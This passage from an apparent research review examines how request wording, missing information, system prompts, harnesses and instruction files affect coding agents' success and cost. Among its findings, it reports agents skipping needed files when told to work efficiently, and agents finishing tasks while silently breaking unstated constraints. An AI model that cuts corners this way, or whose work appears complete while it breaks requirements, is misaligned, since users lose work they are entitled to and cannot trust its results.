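Five runs per prompt are very few. If the wording made no difference and three of the ten runs were going to fail anyway, all three would be in the efficiency group about 8% of the time. The trajectories make the result more convincing, because the agents skipped the file they needed and the instruction gave them a reason to skip it. Weinberger and Hozez would keep the instruction but add a requirement to check the repository for evidence when the specification is unclear.

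#### The harness changes the effect

An instruction may not have the same effect in every harness. Telling the agent to read the whole repository before editing increased reasoning by 1.1 to 2.4 times in PI.DEV and by 4 to 4.8 times in Claude Code. Cutting the prompt to only the goal reduced reasoning for four of five models in Claude Code, whose system prompt already includes a method of working.

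The harness also affected cost more than any of the prompt sentences did. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV, with about the same success rate. It sent far more fixed prompt text and took two to seven times as many turns. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in PI.DEV, but the tasks were so easy that most of this testing had no errors to catch.

### Early edits and successful agents

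Mehtiyev and Assunção had no control over the prompts, but they studied much harder tasks. They used trajectories that developers had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, covering eight harnesses and 14 language models or combinations of models. They sorted every step into one of 13 categories, such as a clean edit, an edit with a syntax error, a passing test or a failing test. Because nearly all the agents attempted all 500 tasks, they could compare different agents on the same task.

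Across the 19 agents, those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to resolve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Agents that spent more of their steps on tests and other checks tended to do better, though the correlation was weaker, at +0.50. These correlations don't establish that an instruction such as "read the code before you edit it" will raise an agent's success rate.

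The data can't establish whether the instruction itself helps. The agents that edited earliest ran older models, such as Claude 3 Opus, which started editing almost immediately on every task and resolved 15.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps and resolved more than 78%, but it is a better model in many other ways. Each agent also kept nearly the same habits on small and large repairs, so early editing may just be a habit of weaker models. One agent, which ran the model Doubao in the harness Trae, resolved 78.5% of the tasks with almost no testing. To isolate the instruction's effect, someone would have to add it to one agent's prompt and rerun the same tasks.

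### Whether stronger models depend less on the prompt

Two open-source harnesses in these data have very different system prompts. SWE-agent's is about 350 characters long and lists a few steps: explore, reproduce the bug, edit, verify, and consider edge cases. OpenHands' is 5,602 characters long and has sections on topics such as efficiency, code quality, workflow, and debugging. If detailed standing instructions help weak models more than strong ones, the performance gap between the two harnesses should shrink as models improve.

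| Model | Resolution rates in two harnesses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent 33.6%, OpenHands 53.0% | 19.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent 66.6%, OpenHands 70.4% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands 78.3%, Sonar 79.2% | 0.9 |

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the system prompt influences stronger models less, and that a short prompt may be preferable for them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two harnesses led to different mixes of tool calls but similar amounts of checking (18.2 and 20.0 actions per run).

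The three gaps are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on which harnesses are compared. The last gap uses a different pair from the other two, since the data include no run of Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent. A third harness, EPAM-AI, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent with the same model. Using that pair in the middle row would make the gaps 19.4, 10.2 and 0.9, a much slower decline.

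Each agent also ran only once per task, and identical runs on this benchmark can differ by several points, so the gaps of 3.8 and 0.9 points could be due to chance. The first gap, 19.4 points, is far too large for that, so the drop from the first model to the second is probably real, but the drop from the second to the third may not be.

Part of the narrowing could come from the benchmark, because agents that solve most of the tasks have less room to differ. But this can't explain all of it, because the gap also shrank relative to the number of failures. SWE-agent failed 41% more tasks than OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 13% more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Memorised solutions are harder to rule out as a cause, since a model that remembers a repair needs little guidance from any prompt.

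The largest problem is that the harnesses differ in much more than their prompts. They have different editing tools and ways of managing a run's history, and developers submitted the results at different times. An older model might have struggled with SWE-agent because of its editing command, and would then have done just as badly if OpenHands' long prompt had replaced SWE-agent's own. A direct test would keep one harness, change only the system prompt, and run an older and a newer model several times with each version.

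In Weinberger and Hozez's experiments, newer models still responded strongly to added instructions. Kimi-K3, a successor to two of the models in the main experiment, wrote 16.6 times as much reasoning as usual when told to develop several approaches. Its usual median was only 55 tokens, so the total remained below that of its predecessors. Claude Sonnet 5 produced about two and a half times as much output after the same instruction, but only about 1.3 times as much when told to think deeply. Both models solved nearly all these small tasks whatever the prompt, so the results concern effort and cost and can't show whether success on hard tasks has become less sensitive to prompts.

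A stronger model should respond to clear instructions, since users want an agent that does what they ask, but it is more useful to know whether it still succeeds when an instruction is poorly phrased or incomplete. The evidence on Claude suggests that it came to depend less on detailed guidance about how to work, at least between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Strong models may still be unable to work out what a user has left unsaid. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but having great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgement based partly on other users' reactions, not a measurement, but it concerns one of the strongest models available in November 2026.

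### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much a strong model can still depend on the rest of its prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, not a coding test, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, lists the model at 100% in its *Results* for 17 November 2026, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

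The setups differ in what they carry over between steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model keeps, and a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter harness.

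OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

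OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the prompt and runs them the same way in Codex, so the official harness gave the model a kind of history it had not been trained on. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. Both positions make sense, because a common harness shows how models perform under the same minimal conditions, while an adapted one shows what a customer can get from a particular model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

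This report classes the gap of about 30 points as prompt dependency and missing information. The gap does not measure sensitivity to wording, because the setups differed mainly in how much of the model's earlier thinking reached the next prompt. A coding agent might lose less in the same situation, because it can reopen the files it has changed, list its edits and rerun the tests. The small teaching agent Ark, for example, works with only its four latest steps and a summary. But the reasons for rejecting an earlier approach are often recorded only in the model's earlier thinking, and a bug has deleted such reasoning in a real coding agent, as the section on standing instructions describes.

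The loss of history also made reasoning effort matter more. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the version released in September, scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six reasoning effort settings. With the provider adapter, scores at the same six settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. Scores that close to 100% have little room to vary, but the model still did far better with its history intact and effort set to "none" than without its history at maximum effort.

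## Writing the request: wording against information

Most people who use a coding agent never edit its system prompt, but they write every request themselves. They can try to improve the phrasing or the facts they include. In published tests, the effect of changing a request ranged from zero to more than 60 points, largely because some tests changed the phrasing and others changed the facts.

### Early tests on single functions

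The tests from 2022 to 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they used models that wrote one short Python function from one prompt, with no repository to search and no way to run the code.

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 kinds of small change to such prompts, including typos, paraphrases, renamed functions and extra blank lines. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the changed prompts kept their meaning. The model InCoder-6B solved one task, checking whether all the numbers in a list differ, when the description ended in the garbled phrase "are different from each other are not". When the description was paraphrased more cleanly as "see if all numbers differ from each other", it wrote a function that returned the opposite answer.

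*ReCode* counts a task as solved only if the model solves every changed version of it, which makes models look more fragile than an average would. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 59% of the time.

*NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 52 people who had used language models to write code and kept the 18 kinds of change to a request that most of them considered realistic. On six small open models, these changes lowered success by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by up to 21.2%. In one case, repeating the word "it" made StarCoder leave out the step that treated upper- and lower-case letters as the same.

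*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) changed the content of task descriptions, whereas both earlier studies tried to change only the wording. It used GPT-4 to make the descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and five reviewers checked the results. One task was to write a function that calculates the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version left out "triangular", and the model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. Across seven models, success fell by roughly 20 to 40 points, depending on the flaw.

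The contradictory descriptions reduced performance the most. GPT-4 solved 73.8% of one set of tasks from the original descriptions, 45.1% from the incomplete ones and 6.7% from the contradictory ones. The 6.7% figure is a poor measure of robustness because the tests still checked the original task. A model failed if it followed the wrong half of a contradiction, even though nothing in the prompt showed which half was wrong.

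The ambiguous descriptions are harder to classify. In one, the prism became a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which changes the wording but also loses information, because it no longer names the shape.

### Changing style and facts separately

*RealSWE* is the most direct test of wording against information on coding agents. It first compared 718 real requests from SWE-chat, a dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents, with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the problem or the feature, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The behaviour the user wanted was stated in 5.4% of the real bug reports and 73.5% of those in the benchmarks. Most real requests were also casual, while nearly all the benchmark descriptions were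 formal.

The researchers then produced several versions of 381 benchmark tasks, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the original text of each bug report into the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the environment (such as the operating system and package versions) and anything else. It sorted each feature request into the feature, the motivation and anything else. It then rewrote each part in the style of a typical real request, as a casual and confident command, but kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged. All versions of a task share the same tests.

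Seven models attempted each version of the tasks three times in the same small harness. When the requests had the length and content of real ones, every model resolved fewer tasks, with losses of 4.0 to 8.0 points and an average of 6.4. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven also cost more per task, so any extra work they did failed to make up for the missing text.

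That comparison changes style and information together. To separate them, the researchers tested four of the models, removing one category at a time. The table shows the results for bug fixes.

| What the bug report contains | Average of four models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 56.2% | 54.5–59.4% |
| The same information in a casual style | 56.2% | 55.0–57.8% |
| As above, without the miscellaneous details | 54.5% | 51.6–57.1% |
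| Also without the environment | 55.2% | 54.2–56.6% |
| Also without the reproduction steps | 54.4% | 52.8–56.6% |
| Only the problem, without the desired behaviour | 46.4% | 45.3–48.1% |

On average, the change of style made no difference for bug fixes and lowered results by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons (four models, two kinds of task) was statistically significant. A modest effect on a particular model is still possible. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

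Removing the desired behaviour from the report lowered success by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. With the two DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other categories raised success in all ten comparisons, seven of them significant. Length can't explain this, because a report with the problem and the desired behaviour did 3.8 to 6.1 points better than one with the problem and miscellaneous details.

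The other three categories together added 1.8 points, and removing them never caused a significant loss. MiMo V2.5 did significantly better without the environment details. An agent can often look these details up. For 101 of the candidate bug reports, the researchers had taken them from the container in which the agent works. Reproduction steps added nothing measurable on average, but they may still be essential for a particular bug.

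For feature requests, adding the motivation helped most, by 3.4 points on average, but the gain was significant for only one of the four models. A feature description already states what the user wants, so an extra sentence has less to add.

#### How far the eight points can be trusted

The researchers merged SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements, which its tests check, into the task descriptions before sorting the text. Removing the desired behaviour from the Pro tasks therefore probably removed many of those requirements too. A single sentence from a user would supply less information, so adding it may gain less than eight points.

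The study also used only tasks whose descriptions contained every category of information, because all the versions had to be made from them, although the researchers filled in missing environment details. These tasks were harder than the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of them from the original text, compared with 63.0% of the others. The seven models did not include the strongest of the time, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Each agent got a single request with no follow-up, whereas a real user could correct a misunderstanding. A model wrote the casual versions, which may be tidier than what people type in a hurry.

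Model rankings also changed, though the evidence is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers counted a task as resolved if at least two of the three runs succeeded, MiMo gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen, which was just significant (p = 0.040). In the plain averages it gained only 1.5 points and ended half a point ahead. The researchers also picked this pair from 21 possible pairs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

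### Studies that changed both at once

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble the requests that developers type. *RealSWE* points out that their rewrites changed several properties of a task description at once. A lower score after such a rewrite shows that the benchmark's polished text was helping, but not whether the missing facts or the new style caused the drop. The 6.4-point loss above has the same ambiguity, which only the step-by-step removal resolves.

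Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report that word choice has large effects in general language tasks, some of which involve writing code. They used a model to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. A second model answered every prompt once, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also had smaller differences in grade between their variants. Instructions with high, consistent grades contained more technical terms and more explicit commands, such as "compare and contrast".

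Many of the variants changed more than the wording. Two of the ten added vague conditions such as "if applicable", and two more surrounded the task with unrelated facts or fiction. The grader judged all the answers against the original instruction, so a reasonable answer to a vague variant could lose points. The grader was also told to give different scores for even subtle differences, which guarantees some spread in the scores, and chance adds more because each prompt got only one answer.

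The link between high grades and low spread is partly arithmetic, because a single bad answer lowers the average and increases the spread. If all eleven answers to an instruction score 95, the average is 95 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them drops to 45, the average falls to about 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 14.

Xie and colleagues also tested prompts that a program had rewritten to add technical terms and explicit commands. On coding tasks, the average grade rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. In their example, "Write a python function to sort a list" becomes a request to use the QuickSort algorithm, handle empty lists and return a new list. The new prompt specifies three things that the original left open, so the gain doesn't show that better wording would help if the information stayed the same.

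### Tests on newer models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, by making each task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. Each of five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and kept to all the constraints.

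| What the agent was missing | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

These losses are far larger than eight points, mainly because the changes were more drastic. A bug report without the desired behaviour still describes the bug, and the agent still has the code. Huang and colleagues removed facts the result depended on, sometimes from the tool descriptions as well as the request, and they supplied tools that led to wrong sources. Agents that stopped to ask a question received no reply. The zero in the last row partly results from the design, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it hasn't been given. But missing constraints are also dangerous in practice, because the agents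 finished as often as before and a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when something was missing or ambiguous. Their order stayed the same when the researchers estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. This is stronger evidence than the MiMo result that rankings change, although it comes from general command-line and office work as well as programming.

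*AM-Bench* did not test pure rewording. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a closer test, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses. They will measure how often the agent loads the right skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task), which is different from whether it completes the task. One version of each request gives only the symptom, another names a technique, and a third adds "Please fix this as soon as possible." A fourth tells the agent to gather information first, and a fifth adds an unrelated job. Only the request for speed changes neither the task nor the method. With ten runs of each version per task and setup, only large differences are likely to be significant.

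### Why the results are compatible

A model that writes a single function has only the prompt to work from, so if a typo or an odd paraphrase leads it to misread the task, it has no other source to correct the mistake. A coding agent soon has thousands of tokens of code and test results in its context, and these usually clarify what a clumsy phrase meant. The agent can also find some of the facts a user leaves out. It can query the installed package versions and often reproduce the bug itself.

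The repository is less help with a decision that the user hasn't stated. Code shows what a program does, and sometimes nearby functions or documentation suggest what it should do. But if two repairs are reasonable, the agent has to guess which one the user wants. That would explain why information about the desired behaviour mattered in *RealSWE* when information about the environment did not, and why missing goals hurt performance so much in *AM-Bench*.

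The models have improved as well. The six in *NLPerturbator* had roughly 6 to 16 billion parameters, while some in *RealSWE* have around a trillion. The newer models also worked as agents, so the comparison can't show how much of the added robustness came from the model and how much from the agent loop.

The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. *RealSWE* changed the tone but left every file path and error message unchanged, whereas the early tests also damaged words. Claude Opus 4.5's score on multiple-choice questions fell far more with typos and similar changes than with a model's paraphrases. Users can therefore write casually with some confidence, but a misspelt function name might still make an agent search in the wrong place.

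Even when the average stays the same, a new phrasing may help the agent solve some tasks and cause it to fail as many others. Rewording is therefore a poor general strategy, even if it happens to work on one persistent bug.

### One bug report in three versions

One of the bare requests in *RealSWE* concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator. Sphinx reported a duplicate in a project's glossary when two terms differed only in capitalization. The first version below comes from the benchmark, where the text of the warning follows it. The other two are illustrations.

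| Version | Request | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." | |
| Reworded | "The glossary complains about duplicates when only the capitals differ, please sort it out." | Phrasing |
| With the desired behaviour | The bare request, followed by "MySQL and mysql should count as two separate terms." | One added fact |

After either of the first two versions, an agent could keep both terms or merge them into one entry, and either repair would make the error disappear. If the project wants two separate terms, the merge will fail its tests, however politely or precisely the user described the error. The added sentence rules out the merge.

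The evidence supports adding a sentence that states the desired behaviour and leaving the phrasing alone. Across the bug fixes in *RealSWE*, including the desired behaviour raised the average resolution rate from 46.4% to 54.4%. One short sentence may help less, but it takes almost no effort to write. It will help most when the report allows more than one repair. The title of the Django username bug already implies that the validator should reject names with a trailing newline, so a sentence saying so would add little.

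The user should also paste the warning exactly as it appeared. All the *RealSWE* versions preserved error messages, so the results don't show that an agent can do without them. If the repair must not break existing links to glossary terms, the user should say so in the request, because the *AM-Bench* agents regularly broke rules they had not been given.

Trying each version of a request once on a single bug won't show which is better, because runs of the same request differ so much. A user who rewords a request and gets a quicker repair may have had a luckier run.

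## Writing and changing standing instructions

A bad line in a system prompt can affect far more tasks than one badly worded request, because it is sent to the model on every call, for every user. When such a line makes the agent perform worse, users can't tell whether the cause is the prompt, the model or chance.

### One line in Claude Code's system prompt

In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write a lot, so it added length limits to the system prompt. The model was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, weeks of internal testing showed no loss on the evaluations the company ran. Anthropic released the limits with the model on April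 16.

Users were already complaining that Claude Code had gotten worse. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the length limits on April 20, four days after releasing them.

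Anthropic says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't explain how. A 25-word limit may have cut notes that the model would have used in later steps. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

The published account also doesn't give the name or size of the evaluation, or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. With so many comparisons, the drop could be due to chance. But that is less likely for a drop on two models than for a drop on one, and deleting a line about brevity has little downside, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to delete it.

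#### A bug that deleted the model's reasoning

Another fault changed the prompt without changing any instruction. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the prompt at later steps includes the reasons for earlier edits. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to speed up resuming sessions that had been idle for over an hour. By then the server no longer held the old prompt in its cache, a store that reduces the processing needed for repeated text, so the harness would delete the older reasoning once and send a shorter prompt.

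Because of a bug, the harness deleted the agent's earlier reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Users said the agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

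The faulty change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took over a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would not have triggered the bug, however many tasks it had.

Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium between March 4 and April 7. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

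#### The new procedure and its limits

Anthropic then tightened its rules for changing the system prompt:

1. Run a broad set of evaluations for every change, separately for each model.
2. Continue the ablations, to learn what each line does.
3. Apply a line written for one model only to that model.
4. Give any change that might make the agent less capable a longer trial period, then release it gradually.

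The company also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers get.

Ablation takes many runs if the goal is to detect a drop as small as 3 points. Removing each line in turn from the 33-line system prompt of Ark, the small teaching agent, gives 33 shorter prompts to compare with the full one. Detecting a 3-point difference requires roughly four runs of each of 500 tasks per prompt. That makes 68,000 runs across the 34 prompts for a single model, and at least one false alarm would still be likely.

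Removing one line at a time can also miss the harm or benefit of a pair of lines. If two lines state the same rule, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Gradual release helps with problems that no benchmark covers, such as those in sessions left idle over lunch, but only if the company can tell a real decline from ordinary complaints, which it couldn't do at first in March.

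### The 80% cut

By July 2026, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models. In the transcript *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explained that they thought the old prompt constrained the newer models too much.

Examples were one cause. Models from around the time of Claude Opus 4 needed many of them, but newer models produced better ideas than the examples and performed better without them. The team also removed prohibitions. Shihipar said that a model follows "do not do this" very strongly and gets confused if a user's request or a skill later calls for the forbidden thing. The team added more background information in their place.

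Wu described a third problem, instructions that are right in 90% of cases but apply in all of them. The old prompt told the model to always verify changes to a user interface, which is excessive when a user wants one word on a button changed quickly. The new prompt explains why server tests alone can't show what a user will see, and tells the model to run the app after larger changes. Wu immediately criticized the new version too, because it doesn't define what counts as a larger change.

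This account comes from the maker, and the team gave no scores. Wu said the team isn't completely confident that a change to the system prompt improves the product, though it runs many evaluations to catch drops in performance. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6 in a guide that Willison quotes. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut total tokens by 41 to 66%. Neither company published the prompts it compared.

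The cut also applies only to the strongest models, while older ones still receive the full prompt. Claude Code therefore still depends on its prompt, and its makers now maintain different prompts for different models.

### Independent tests of length

None of the independent experiments compares Claude Code's old system prompt with the new one. The closest evidence, from instruction files and skills, suggests that length alone matters little.

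McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how often a coding agent followed one easily checked rule in a CLAUDE.md file, which required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines and the rule's position from top to bottom. Neither had a detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. For length, the statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. The experiment tested only one trivial rule, so a long file may still interfere with harder ones.

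In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured success instead. They gave Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 between 0 and 50 general rules, such as "run tests before committing", and tested it on 58 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it solved only some of the time. Average pass rates stayed between 59% and 67%, with no significant difference.

Shorter standing instructions may not save much money. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that 95% of the input came from the cache, which made it cheap. Skill length varied by more than half across the conditions, but total tokens varied by only about a tenth. A small model succeeded less often with skills that language models had rewritten, but shortening the skills with a program that kept the original sentences did no harm.

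If makers do get better results from shorter prompts, the most likely cause is the content they removed, such as unnecessary instructions to verify every change. The narrowing gap between harnesses with short and long system prompts is consistent with the makers' claim but doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length.

#### Whether prohibitions help

Anthropic's advice to use fewer prohibitions seems to conflict with the title of *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 hand-written rules on 35 tasks, removing one rule at a time. Three rules each lowered the pass rate by more than 5 points when removed, and all three were prohibitions: no refactoring of unrelated code, no new dependencies, and no changes to unrelated files. Four others each raised it by more than 5 points when removed, and all were positive instructions, such as "handle edge cases".

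The pattern depends on very few tasks. Without the ban on unrelated refactoring, the agent solved seven fewer of the 35 tasks. For the other two prohibitions, the differences were three and two tasks. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The pattern also disappears if the cutoff is 10 points instead of 5. In a separate test of each rule alone, the ban on new dependencies was among the most harmful, and the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it had solved before.

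The same paper reports that random rules raised the success rate as much as expert ones, from 50.0% to 63.8%. All seven sets of rules beat the run without rules, but they were all compared with the same run, so if that run scored low by chance, every set would look better than it was. Another measurement without rules gave 60.3%. Rules of any kind may make the agent more careful, but the data fit equally well with most of these rules having no effect.

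Both pieces of advice can be right. A ban on unrelated refactoring rarely conflicts with what a user wants, and the user can say so when it does. A ban in a commercial system prompt, however, applies to millions of unforeseen requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested a different model, Opus 4.6, while the Claude Code team was describing Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

### Instruction files on real tasks

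*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code can each look through a repository and draft this file when given a single command. This is the simplest form of automatic prompt generation, because no program tests the draft on any tasks.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai, tested both kinds of file in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, both without an instruction file and with one the agent had drafted. The projects in that benchmark have no developer-written files, so the researchers also built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that do. Each agent attempted every task once in each condition. The table shows the success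 rates on CTXBENCH.

| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

With model-written files, average success fell by about 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37) and half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87), but neither change was statistically significant. These files raised the average cost of a task by 23% and 20%, respectively. Developer-written files raised average success by 2.4 points, also not a significant change (p = 0.21), and raised cost by about 19%.

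The only significant difference in success was between developer-written and model-written files. Gloaguen and colleagues report that developers' files did 7% better on average (p = 0.038). This is evidently a relative figure, since the averages in the table are 62.0% and 57.8%, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the other success differences in the paper are given in points. With Holm's correction for the three comparisons on CTXBENCH, the p-value would rise to about 0.11. The result is a reason to prefer a developer's file to a generated one, but it does not prove that a developer's file is better than none.

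#### Why the files cost more

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files when they had an instruction file. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with model-written files on SWE-bench Lite. The only sign of confusion was that GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for the instruction file and reread it, although it was already in the prompt.

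Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, tasks cost 21% less on CTXBENCH and 16% less on SWE-bench Lite, and success did not change significantly on either benchmark.

Most of the model-written files contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner, probably because the project's other documentation already had the same information. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated overview may therefore be worth having for a project with no README.

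CTXBENCH probably underestimates how much a good file can help ordinary users. Each task comes with a detailed, model-written description that includes the expected behaviour, which most real requests lack. The tests also check only whether the code works, so a file that made the agent follow the project's naming rules would not raise the score, even though a reviewer would value the change.

### Why the studies disagree

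Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to have found the opposite effect on efficiency. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the agent produced 20% fewer output tokens on average, and its median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds.

The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. In Lulla's runs, output was less than 2% of the input and median total tokens rose by about 1%, so the typical run was faster but not clearly cheaper. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the price of the whole run. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues also saw GPT-5.2 use 20% more reasoning tokens with developer-written files, and reasoning counts as output.

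The tasks and files differed as well. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files. Before the experiment, they also filtered the instruction files, keeping only those that described the project, its structure and its conventions. CTXBENCH includes larger changes, and its developer-written instruction files range from 24 words to about 2,000.

More importantly, Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the patches worked. They inspected 50 outputs and confirmed that each contained a serious attempt at the task. Their data therefore can't show whether a run was short because the agent found the right file quickly or because it stopped too soon, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when an instruction to work efficiently led it to skip a requirements file.

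Chance may account for some of the rest. The closest match between the two experiments is Codex with GPT-5.2 and developer-written files. In Gloaguen's data, the average cost of this setup rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, but the margins of error were $0.11 and $0.23, so the true cost may not have changed. The increase is reliable only when all four agents are combined.

#### A third experiment with two agents

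*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared three conditions on Claude Code and Codex: no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, in that order, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With 17 tasks from three repositories, the experiment would often have missed even a 30-point effect, so it adds little to the evidence on success rates.

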